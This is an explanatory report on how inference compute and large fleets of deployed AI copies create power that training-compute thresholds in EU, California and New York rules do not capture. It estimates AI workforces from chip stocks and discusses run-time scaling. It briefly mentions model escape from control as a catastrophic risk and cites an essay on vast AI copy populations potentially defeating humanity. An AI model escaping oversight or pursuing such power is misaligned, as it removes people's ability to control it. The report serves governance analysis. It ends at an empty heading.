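# Inference Compute and Deployed AI Labor as Sources of Power That Training Caps Miss

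## Training caps, inference and AI labor: the basic terms

AI companies use computing power, or compute, for training and inference. Training is the long calculation that sets a model's internal numbers, its weights, before anyone uses it. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to questions or working software. Most laws that single out AI models by compute use the amount spent on training. Legislators set a threshold, and a developer whose model takes more compute than that to train must meet certain requirements or, under some proposals, may not train it at all. But a company can also gain power by running one finished model as a very large workforce, and a limit on training does not directly restrict that.

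Suppose two firms hold the same model, trained under the same cap. The smaller firm has the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100s (a widely used data-center AI chip) to run it on, and the larger has the equivalent of a million. The cap equalizes individual copies of the model, so a copy at either firm does equally well, luck aside, when given the same task and computing time. But the cap doesn't limit how many copies each firm can run. If the smaller firm's chips can keep 50,000 copies busy, the larger firm's can keep five million busy.

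A training cap can still limit what many copies of a model do together, at least on tasks that don't divide into parts. Five million copies of a model that can't design a working enzyme may fail to design one together. On tasks that do divide, the larger firm keeps its whole advantage. Running millions of copies is realistic. In *The finances of AI*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and spending, Jason Li estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents (copies of a leading model working through tasks on their own) at once.

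### Operations, chips and copies

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares total FLOP to the distance a car has traveled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

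Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes one conversion, which divides a chip's theoretical number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's figure of 1,979 trillion. By this measure, Nvidia's newer GB200 equals about 2.5 H100s and Amazon's Trainium2 about two thirds of one. The measure is crude for inference, where memory often limits a chip before its arithmetic speed does.

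Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Inference has no natural end, and because every token requires calculation, the total number of operations grows for as long as the model works. An instance is one running copy of a model working on one task. An organization's inference fleet is all the chips it uses to run models, and AI labor is the work those models do in place of people or alongside them.

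The time needed to perform a given number of operations depends on how much computing capacity a firm has. Two American state laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify the most advanced models. If chips reach a third of their rated speed in practice, the firm with a million H100-equivalents can perform that many operations in about 42 hours, while the firm with 10,000 needs nearly six months. In a year of continuous inference, the larger firm performs about 200 times 10^26 operations, none of which count toward a training cap because the model is already complete. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* states that total inference compute for widely used systems can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

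### Training thresholds in law

A training threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, but it doesn't itself forbid anything. A training cap is a limit on how much compute anyone may use to train one model. People often confuse the two, and the laws in force or about to take effect contain only thresholds.

The EU's AI Act sets the lowest threshold. Under the July 27, 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can change the threshold. It can also decide to classify a model this way using the criteria listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, which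 begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the amount of training compute.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who trains such a model must publish a transparency report when releasing it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

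New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 and revenue thresholds as California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The act does not limit the size of the models that developers may train if they meet a filing requirement, which is its closest provision to a prohibition. Under the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the regulator's costs.

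President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first American threshold. It required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump's Executive Order 14148 revoked it on January 20, 2025 (The White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

The two state laws cover running models in one respect. Large developers must address internal use (running their own models for their own purposes) in their frameworks, and must send the state regular summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risk it creates. A regulator could learn something from this about a large internal AI workforce. But both laws define catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must result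 from a model's help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The definition doesn't cover a company that becomes very powerful by lawful means with models that do exactly what it tells them, or lawful activity by the federal government.

The laws also apply to whoever trained the model. Companies that only license, host or deploy other developers' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. If the firm with 10,000 chips trained the shared model and the firm with a million only licenses it, New York's duties apply to the smaller firm.

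*The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives good reasons for starting with training compute: it tracks capability fairly well, developers can estimate it before they begin and outsiders can check it afterwards, and a threshold spares universities and small firms because only rich companies can afford very much of it. The paper also acknowledges that a focus on training misses inference, and that more inference compute would let a malicious user run many instances of a model in parallel, for example to spread disinformation or manipulate markets. It leaves open whether inference should have a threshold as well.

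Real caps exist as proposals. The article describes tiered schemes in which nobody may develop or deploy a model above the top level, with narrow exceptions such as a multinational safety consortium or a training run with strong evidence of safety. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, consider enforcing caps through physical limits on the networking between chips. Such limits would make it hard to combine chips for one very large training run, but would hinder inference much less, since separate instances need to exchange little data.

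### Runs, systems and stocks

A limit on compute can attach to a training run, to a running system, or to an actor's whole stock of chips.

A cap on a training run counts the operations that go into one model and stops counting when training ends. The two firms pass or fail together because they hold the same weights. This is the only one of the three that clearly excludes inference.

A limit on a running system would apply to some measure of the model in use, perhaps the number of instances or the operations per second they use, so it would necessarily cover inference. It would also need a definition of "one system" that an operator can't evade by splitting a service in two, which is a problem for the design of inference caps.

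A limit on a stock of chips counts every chip regardless of use, so it covers inference as well as training. The same chip can often do both. Such a limit could restrict a firm with a million chips without restricting one with 10,000.

Two American measures have come close to regulating the stock of chips. Executive Order 14110 had a second reporting rule, described by Sastry and colleagues, that required companies to report any computing cluster in a single data center with more than 10^20 operations per second (about 50,000 H100-equivalents by the 8-bit measure) and fast enough connections between its machines. The rule only required reporting, and it ended with the order. The export controls of October 2022 were stronger because they prohibited the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organizations, and an undelivered chip can be used for neither training nor inference. But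 those controls applied to buyers by country and did not limit how many chips an American company could hold.

Two more terms come from general industry regulation. The AI industry has layers, in which some companies make chips, some rent out chips in data centers (the cloud), and some develop models. A horizontal cap limits how much of one layer a single actor may hold or use. For example, a rule that no company may use more than 500,000 H100-equivalents would be a horizontal cap on computing capacity, and a limit on a stock. Structural separation bars one company from operating in two layers, such as selling cloud services and developing models. That rule would break up Alphabet, which owns chips, a cloud business and the developer Google DeepMind. It would change little at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies. Its effect on the size of any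 company's inference fleet is far from clear.

### The chips five developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. The figures cover research, training and inference combined, and include both rented and owned chips.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
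| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's number has a fairly firm basis because the company disclosed its electrical capacity, which was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted the gigawatts into chips using the mix of products Nvidia was selling, and found that computing capacity grew roughly 17-fold over two years. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gave 1.64 million, close to the main estimate. Anthropic's number has a weaker basis because it relies on a memo that OpenAI, a rival, wrote for its own investors. For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI had to judge what share of the parent company's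 chips goes to the AI lab, and it describes its Meta judgment as "vibe-sy" in its documentation. The estimates are too uncertain to give much weight to the order of the top two.

Among these five, the largest median is less than three times the smallest, far short of a hundredfold gap. Gaps of roughly that size do appear when smaller developers are included. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on inference compute in 2025. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, spent $9 million in the first half of that year, and its competitor MiniMax spent $38 million in the first three quarters. At annual rates, Anthropic spent about 150 times as much as Z.ai and 50 times as much as MiniMax. Spending doesn't measure chips directly, and these companies run different models, but the gaps are of the same order of magnitude as the one in the example.

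The five labs together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used around 10% to 15%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Much of the rest runs things like advertising and recommendation systems. Its owners could run a licensed model on some of it without training anything.

A reasonable estimate, with a wide margin of error, is that OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025 and the other half (around 900,000 H100-equivalents) for research and training. In 2024, inference made up a little under a third of the compute spending that Epoch AI lists ($3 billion for training, $1 billion for research and $1.8 billion for inference). Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* uses 40% as OpenAI's inference share. Where's Your Ed At's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* suggests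 a higher share. It reports $8.67 billion of inference spending in the first nine months of 2025, which is already more than half of the $16.3 billion that Epoch AI uses for OpenAI's cloud compute in the whole year. The newsletter's 2024 figure, $3.76 billion, is also about double Epoch AI's, so the two sources may be counting different things.

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, but Epoch AI's September figures don't include a breakdown of that total between research and inference. The split can also change, because a developer with operational control of its chips, meaning the practical ability to decide what they run, can shift them between experiments and serving models. The developer may not have that control over chips that a cloud company uses to serve the developer's models to the cloud company's own customers, and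 Epoch AI notes that the developer may be unable to switch those chips to research.

Even in the research half, most compute goes to work other than the big training runs that a cap would measure. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports this pattern for MiniMax and Z.ai, and Epoch AI had earlier found it at OpenAI for 2024, when most research compute went to experiments. If that still held in 2025, the final runs behind OpenAI's released models took up less than a quarter of its compute.

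## How many AI workers a stock of chips can run

To estimate how much AI labor a fleet of chips can supply, analysts work out how many tokens it can process in a day, then divide by the number of tokens that do one person's daily work:

tokens per day = chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds per day ÷ FLOP per token

workers = tokens per day ÷ tokens per human-equivalent day

This section counts AI workers in human equivalents. One human-equivalent worker is the amount of inference needed to do what a person does in a working day, on tasks the model can do. The count doesn't show how many jobs AI could take over, because most jobs include tasks AI can't do.

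For chips counted in H100-equivalents, the rated speed is the H100's, about 2×10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. Utilization is the share of that speed a fleet achieves in practice. It is low for inference because chips often wait for data from memory and operators can't always group users' requests efficiently. Epoch AI assumes between 5% and 30%, based partly on its estimates for the open models Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, assumes 10% for OpenAI's public services in 2024. The earlier comparison of two firms assumed a third of rated speed, which is closer to what training achieves. At 10%, the firm with a million chips would perform about 60×10^26 operations in a year of inference, instead of 200×10^26.

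FLOP per token depends on the size of the model. For every token, the chip multiplies each weight in use by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Many models use only some of their weights for each token, and only these active parameters count. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, has about a trillion parameters but only 32 billion active ones, so it needs roughly 64 billion FLOP per token. This estimate leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the text before it. As Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains, attention takes more compute as that text gets longer, so the estimate is too low for long documents.

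The number of tokens in a human-equivalent day is the hardest input to estimate, and most of the disagreement about the size of AI workforces comes from it.

### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware to deploy about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It started from press reports suggesting that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. Those 480,000 could perform around 10^25 FLOP a day. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-5, its leading model at the time, but Epoch AI guessed that it had 50 to 300 billion active parameters and so needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. The chips could then produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

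Epoch AI also estimated the same number from usage figures. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At an average of 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI added 25% for software developers who use the model directly, bringing the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI also cited Google's report of 980 trillion tokens a month, a little over 30 trillion a day, as support. This support is weak because Google's totals very likely include the tokens its models read as well as those they write.

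Epoch AI then converted tokens into workers in two ways. One uses the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute. Over eight hours that comes to about 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would equal the thinking of 80 million people. But this assumes a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought.

The other conversion is based on how many tokens a model needs to complete a task. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, timed skilled people on software tasks and gave the same tasks to models. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. An eight-hour day of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would do the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. An hour of human thinking is equivalent to about 30,000 tokens, so GPT-5 needed 3 to 33 times as many to reach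 the same result.

The METR conversion is the better evidence because it compares results, but it covers only software tasks that the model could complete. The exchange rate can also reverse, as in translation, where GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a person would need at thinking speed. Epoch AI therefore combined the two conversions, and its interval spans a factor of 750.

More recent figures on heavy AI use fall inside the METR range. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees each used around 1 million output tokens a day in early 2026. Apple reportedly lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are only a loose check on the range because the tokens assist employees rather than replace them.

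### A fleet of 870,000 chips

Epoch AI's newer figures for OpenAI imply a larger workforce. OpenAI had 1,743,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and about half of them, or 870,000, probably ran models. At 2×10^15 FLOP/s each and 10% utilization, those chips perform about 1.5×10^25 FLOP a day. If the model needs 3×10^11 FLOP per token, which is near the middle of the range for GPT-5, they process about 50 trillion tokens a day.

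At thinking speed, 50 trillion tokens equal the daily output of about 210 million people. The METR conversion gives 6 to 63 million. Dividing Epoch AI's median of 19 trillion tokens by its median of 7 million workers gives a central rate of 2.7 million tokens per worker per day. At that rate, the fleet supplies about 18 million workers. OpenAI couldn't simply use all of them for its own purposes, because the same chips serve around a billion users.

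Such a fleet spends 10^26 FLOP, the training threshold in the California and New York laws, about every week.

The table shows how the 18 million changes when one input moves and the others stay put.

| Input | Central value | Value giving fewer workers | Value giving more workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips running models | 870,000 | 480,000: 10 million | 1,743,000 (the whole fleet): 37 million |
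| Utilization | 10% | 5%: 9 million | 30%: 55 million |
| FLOP per token | 3×10^11 | 6×10^11: 9 million | 1×10^11: 55 million |
| Tokens per worker per day | 2.7 million | 8 million: 6 million | 240,000: 210 million |

With 870,000 chips, the estimated workforce ranges from 1.6 million, if every other input takes its least favorable value, to 1.9 billion, if every other input takes its most favorable. The errors are unlikely to all point the same way, but when the range is this wide, any single number for "OpenAI's AI workforce" deserves little trust.

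Comparisons between firms are much more certain. If two firms run the same model equally efficiently, the uncertain inputs cancel out, so a firm with a hundred times as many chips can run a hundred times as many workers, whether a day's work takes 240,000 tokens or 8 million. Epoch AI's economic model of AI assumes the same proportionality. This proportionality depends on a firm having enough separate work to keep the extra copies busy.

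### Why other estimates differ

Instead of counting tokens, some forecasters divide a stock of compute by the computing power of a human brain, often guessed to be 10^15 FLOP/s. Epoch AI points out that this method gives only about 100,000 workers for the OpenAI fleet behind the 7 million estimate. It describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its figures give a ratio of 70. The fleet of 870,000 chips would equal about 170,000 workers.

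The gap comes from how much computation each worker is assumed to need. A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s performs nearly 9×10^19 operations in 24 hours, while the model in the example does a person's daily work with about 8×10^17. The brain figure is a guess at what a machine might need to do everything a person can do. The token figures come from tasks that models already complete, so they leave out tasks that are hard or impossible for current models.

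Even the brain method can give a very large population if each copy needs little compute and the total stock of compute is huge. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagined the first human-level AI arriving around 2036, taking 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run. The second figure is a tenth of the central estimate in the report he drew on. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years, so whoever trained the system could use the same amount of compute to run several hundred million copies for a year. The number is this large mostly because the assumed training run is 10,000 times the threshold in the state laws. To perform 10^30 FLOP in a year, a company would need about 180 times the computing speed that the example fleet achieves. At 10^14 FLOP/s per copy, that fleet supports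 1.7 million copies.

The AI 2027 forecast, published in April 2025, counts copies of a model instead of human equivalents, which makes its numbers look small. Dean expected a leading company in early 2027 to devote 6% of its compute, about 400,000 H100-equivalents, to automated research. The company would run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second each, rising to 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second by the end of the year. The initial 300,000 copies would produce 6 trillion tokens a day, which equals 25 million people at thinking speed, or about 2 million at the central rate of 2.7 million tokens per person per day. Dean also assumed specialized inference chips that don't yet exist and a much larger model than the one in the example, with 10 trillion parameters against 150 billion active ones.

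The scenario's forecasts for 2027 depend on AI greatly speeding up AI research, but its near-term compute numbers have held up well. Dean forecast that OpenAI would average about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and Epoch AI now estimates that the company's compute grew from 386,000 at the start of that year to 1.74 million at the end.

In *Compute as People*, Milkweed used prices to estimate how much work AI could do. In METR's study, about $80 of model use did work that took people 13 hours, which is roughly $6 per hour of expert work. That is half the hourly cost of renting an H100, so Milkweed treated half an hour of H100 time as equal to an hour of expert labor. The 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had installed by the end of 2024 could then supply 8 million hours of work every hour. Milkweed compared this with about a billion knowledge workers and concluded that AI could add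 only around 1% to their number, even if it could do everything they do.

This comparison understates the number of workers by a factor of three because the chips work around the clock. Chips that do 8 million hours of work per hour match 24 million people working eight-hour days. The formula with the example's inputs gives about 85 million workers for the same 4 million chips. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from using prices, which include the seller's profit as well as the cost of computing.

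*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), the latest large estimate, finds that the world's AI chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents. Because an agent can run for 168 hours a week and an employee works about 40, those agents could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would match the hours of 8 billion workers. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. These totals count only hours, and an agent may get more or less done in an hour than a person does. Companies also won't have all of these chips running by the end of 2027.

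### Memory, speed and reading

Memory often limits how fast chips can run a model, but the formula counts only arithmetic. A model handles a request in two stages. It first reads the whole input, processing many tokens in parallel, and arithmetic speed usually determines how long this takes. It then writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips must fetch the model's weights and stored data about the text so far from memory, and the arithmetic units are idle for much of that time. The speed of this stage therefore depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor.

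Operators get around this by serving many users together, because one fetch of the weights can serve all of them. Epoch AI did an idealized calculation for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack needs almost a millisecond to fetch them, whether it is serving one user or several hundred. With inputs of 8,000 tokens, total output keeps rising until about 870 users share the rack. Beyond that point, the limit is how fast the chips can do arithmetic, and adding users only slows the output each one gets. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the rack reaches that point at 130 users.

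Epoch AI compared its calculation with 111 test runs and found that chips reached only about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth. It then estimated that if all the world's GB200 and GB300 chips had run Kimi K2.6 at the end of 2025, they could have generated 20 billion tokens per second with inputs of 8,000 tokens. The estimate fell to 6 billion with inputs of 25,000 tokens and 500 million with 128,000.

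Most of that 40-fold drop comes from reading longer inputs. The model writes 1,000 tokens per request in each case, so with the longest inputs it reads 128 tokens for every one it writes. The total number of tokens read and written falls only about threefold. Accounting for reading lowers estimates of AI labor, because agents read many files, web pages, error messages and much of their own earlier work. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, agents read about 29 million tokens in an average eight-hour run and wrote 500,000, according to a passage that Milkweed quotes.

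Much of that reading is repetition, which operators can avoid by saving earlier results. Suppose this eliminates four fifths of the reading, as Epoch AI assumes when it prices coding work. An agent like those in RE-Bench would still read almost 12 new tokens for each one it wrote. If the 50 trillion tokens a day in the example had to cover both reading and writing, the number of workers would fall from 18 million to about 1.5 million. The true loss is probably smaller, since chips reach a higher utilization when they read than when they write. Still, by this measure, a fleet can do much more work answering short questions than running agents on long projects.

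An operator also has to choose between running more copies and running each copy faster. Dean gives an example with 1,000 hypothetical inference chips, which together have the arithmetic speed of 100,000 H100s and the bandwidth of 200,000. If each chip holds one model and serves as many tasks as its memory allows, the fleet runs 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second. If the operator instead spreads each model over ten chips and gives it only ten tasks at a time, the fleet runs 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. Each copy is then 30 times as fast, but the fleet's total output falls to about a fifteenth of what it was.

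This qualifies a forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a model could run millions of instances of it, each taking in information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. If we ignore reading, the example fleet writes about 580 million tokens a second. That is enough for nearly 7 million copies at 10 times the speed of human thought, but only 700,000 at 100 times, even before the efficiency loss that Dean describes. Amodei adds that the copies may have to wait for the physical world or for the software they use.

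Newer chips are easing the memory problem. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as computing capacity. Tracking only H100-equivalents would have missed a good part of the growth in potential AI labor.

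### Work the models can't finish

The number of tokens in a human-equivalent day comes from tasks that models complete, so it leaves out failed attempts. A model that succeeds on half its attempts needs twice as many tokens per finished task, and someone has to check which attempts succeeded. The losses are larger on harder work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. For work like that, an estimate based on chips and tokens gives the number of assistants whose output people still have to check and correct.

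As models improve, the same calculation applies to more kinds of work. The number of workers in the example could stay at 18 million while the tasks they can do expand from debugging software to most office work. A company could gain a lot of usable labor this way without adding chips.

### Cheaper inference on the same chips

Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 GPT-5 cost $1 to $10 for debugging that would take an engineer an hour and cost $50 to $100 in pay. Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter from 2023 on, or 13-fold a year. For example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question (Roodman and Bye, *AI is getting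 cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, 2026).

A company can run more AI workers on the chips it already has in several ways. A smaller model that performs equally well needs fewer FLOP per token, and a model that reasons more briefly needs fewer tokens for a day's work. Better software, such as speculative decoding, also helps. In this technique, a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once, which Epoch AI calculates raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times.

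Improvements like these explain only part of the 13-fold fall. Another part comes from cheaper chips, which don't let an operator run more workers on the same fleet. Dean estimates that computation per dollar improves about 1.4-fold a year. Dividing 13 by 1.4 leaves a bit over ninefold, so the 870,000 chips would support about 170 million workers after a year instead of 18 million, at the same level of performance. Attributing the entire fall to improvements other than cheaper chips would overstate the number at about 240 million.

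Shrinking profit margins probably explain some of the rest. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up. At the slower rate, with the same correction for chips, the fleet would grow from 18 million workers to about 60 million in a year. Other measurements vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly price declines of about 3-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 24-fold on another, and declines in token prices of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

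All of these figures hold performance constant. In practice, companies often spend the savings on stronger models that cost more to run, so the number of workers rises more slowly but each can do more. Milkweed assumed that costs would fall tenfold each year and projected that the world's chips could match 1% of knowledge workers in 2025, 10% in 2026 and all of them in 2027. The projection holds only if the models getting cheaper can already do the work, and they still can't do many knowledge workers' tasks.

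A training cap would slow some of these savings, because developers often use extra training to reduce the compute that inference needs. They can train a small model for longer than usual, or train it on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI models output as proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference compute, T is training compute and c is a constant, probably around 1. Doubling either kind of compute then roughly doubles output, although extra training eventually stops helping. A cap limits only T, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's inference capacity for a model of fixed size is growing about 3.4-fold a year.

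## Where training ends and inference begins

A company with spare inference chips can run more copies of its model, and it can also use more compute on each task, which improves each copy's work. This second option, called run-time scaling, matters for training caps because a cap is supposed to limit what each copy can do. A firm with a million chips and a firm with 10,000 have equally good copies only if they give each copy the same computing time, and the larger firm can give much more.

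Chips used to make each AI copy perform better can't be used at the same time to run more copies. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that using 100 times as much inference per task cuts the number of tasks a fleet can handle at once to 1% of what it was. The fleet of 870,000 chips would then supply 180,000 better workers instead of 18 million ordinary ones.

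### How extra compute improves an answer

A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, however hard the question is. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 10^14 operations for a 500-token answer. The simplest way to use more computation on a question is to have the model write out intermediate steps before answering. Each step becomes part of its input, so it can build on an earlier result, detect a mistake or try another approach. If it writes 50,000 tokens in all, it performs about 10^16 operations, plus more for attention over the longer text.

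*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls this sequential scaling. In parallel scaling, the model instead makes many separate attempts at the same task. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. Suppose each attempt at a programming problem has a 5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, using 50 times the compute of a single attempt. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller.

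The operator still has to find the attempt that worked. For a program, it can run tests. For other tasks, it can keep the attempt that a second model scores highest, or take the most common answer. Taking the most common answer only helps if that answer is right, and with a 5% success rate it often won't be. Some systems start several lines of reasoning, drop the weak ones and extend the rest.

Run-time scaling therefore works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. Ord adds that it also suits tasks that take people a long time, since these leave more room for useful thought. The returns diminish as compute grows. A theory by Ellis-Mohr and colleagues reproduces the experimental finding that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase improves accuracy by about the same amount as the last but requires ten times as much additional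 compute.

### One trade between training and inference

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses public test results to estimate how much inference can replace a given amount of training. To score 70% on one of the tests, a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and the best trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Models with a tenth of the training compute therefore needed about 14 times as many tokens. The post gives the exchange rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25-fold, which doesn't match its token counts. Both figures fall within an older Epoch AI estimate, by Villalobos and Atkinson, of 10- to 100-fold.

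The difference in compute is smaller than the difference in tokens, because a smaller model needs fewer operations per token. Developers who want to minimize training compute usually increase a model's parameters and its training data by the same factor. A training run with a tenth of the compute then produces a model with about a third of the parameters, and that model uses about 4.5 times as much compute on the test as the larger one.

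Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much work the model will do. Suppose the larger model needs 3×10^11 FLOP per token, as in the earlier example. One pass through the test then uses about 3×10^16 FLOP with the larger model and about 1.5×10^17 with the smaller one. Training the smaller model took 9×10^24 fewer FLOP, enough to cover the extra compute it uses over about 75 million passes. A developer that wants very good answers to a few hard questions can save compute by training less and letting the model think longer. A company that runs a model as a mass workforce would rather train more. If a cap prevents that, the company can still get the same work done on tasks like these, but it needs about 4.5 times as many chips.

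### Ord's case against training thresholds

Ord argues that the effect of all this on regulation depends on whether companies use the extra inference to serve users or to build their next model. For inference at deployment, the essay offers a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, is given 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model would then perform about as well as one trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP, which would be above every threshold in law. The Forethought essay concluded that this "threatens to break" the whole approach and that there is no easy fix. Today's thresholds identify dangerous models, but a threshold that included inference would have to identify dangerous uses of models,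 because the same weights would fall above or below it depending on how someone ran them.

Owning a model's weights is also worth less if most of the performance comes from inference, because someone who steals the weights or downloads an open model still has to pay for the chips to run it well. Power then depends more on having a large fleet of chips than on having the weights. Ord makes an exception for people who need high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding information about chemical or biological weapons. They don't need a large fleet, and run-time scaling gives them more models to choose from.

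Eight months later Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, softened the conclusion. The revised report finds that inference scaling "complicates" the use of thresholds, but that regulators needn't abandon them. Current methods for using more inference reach plateaus, and the most capable models will probably still be those trained heavily. The report suggests either a second, lower threshold for models post-trained for long reasoning, or capability tests that assume a large inference budget.

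The report also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference compute into account. This qualifies a finding by Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that the thresholds in the EU's act, the revoked American order and Britain's planned rules don't account for inference. That is correct about what triggers the duties, but once a model exceeds the EU's threshold, its developer must consider how people will run it. Ansari concludes that thresholds are useful for a first screening but aren't sufficient on their own.

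### What thresholds still do

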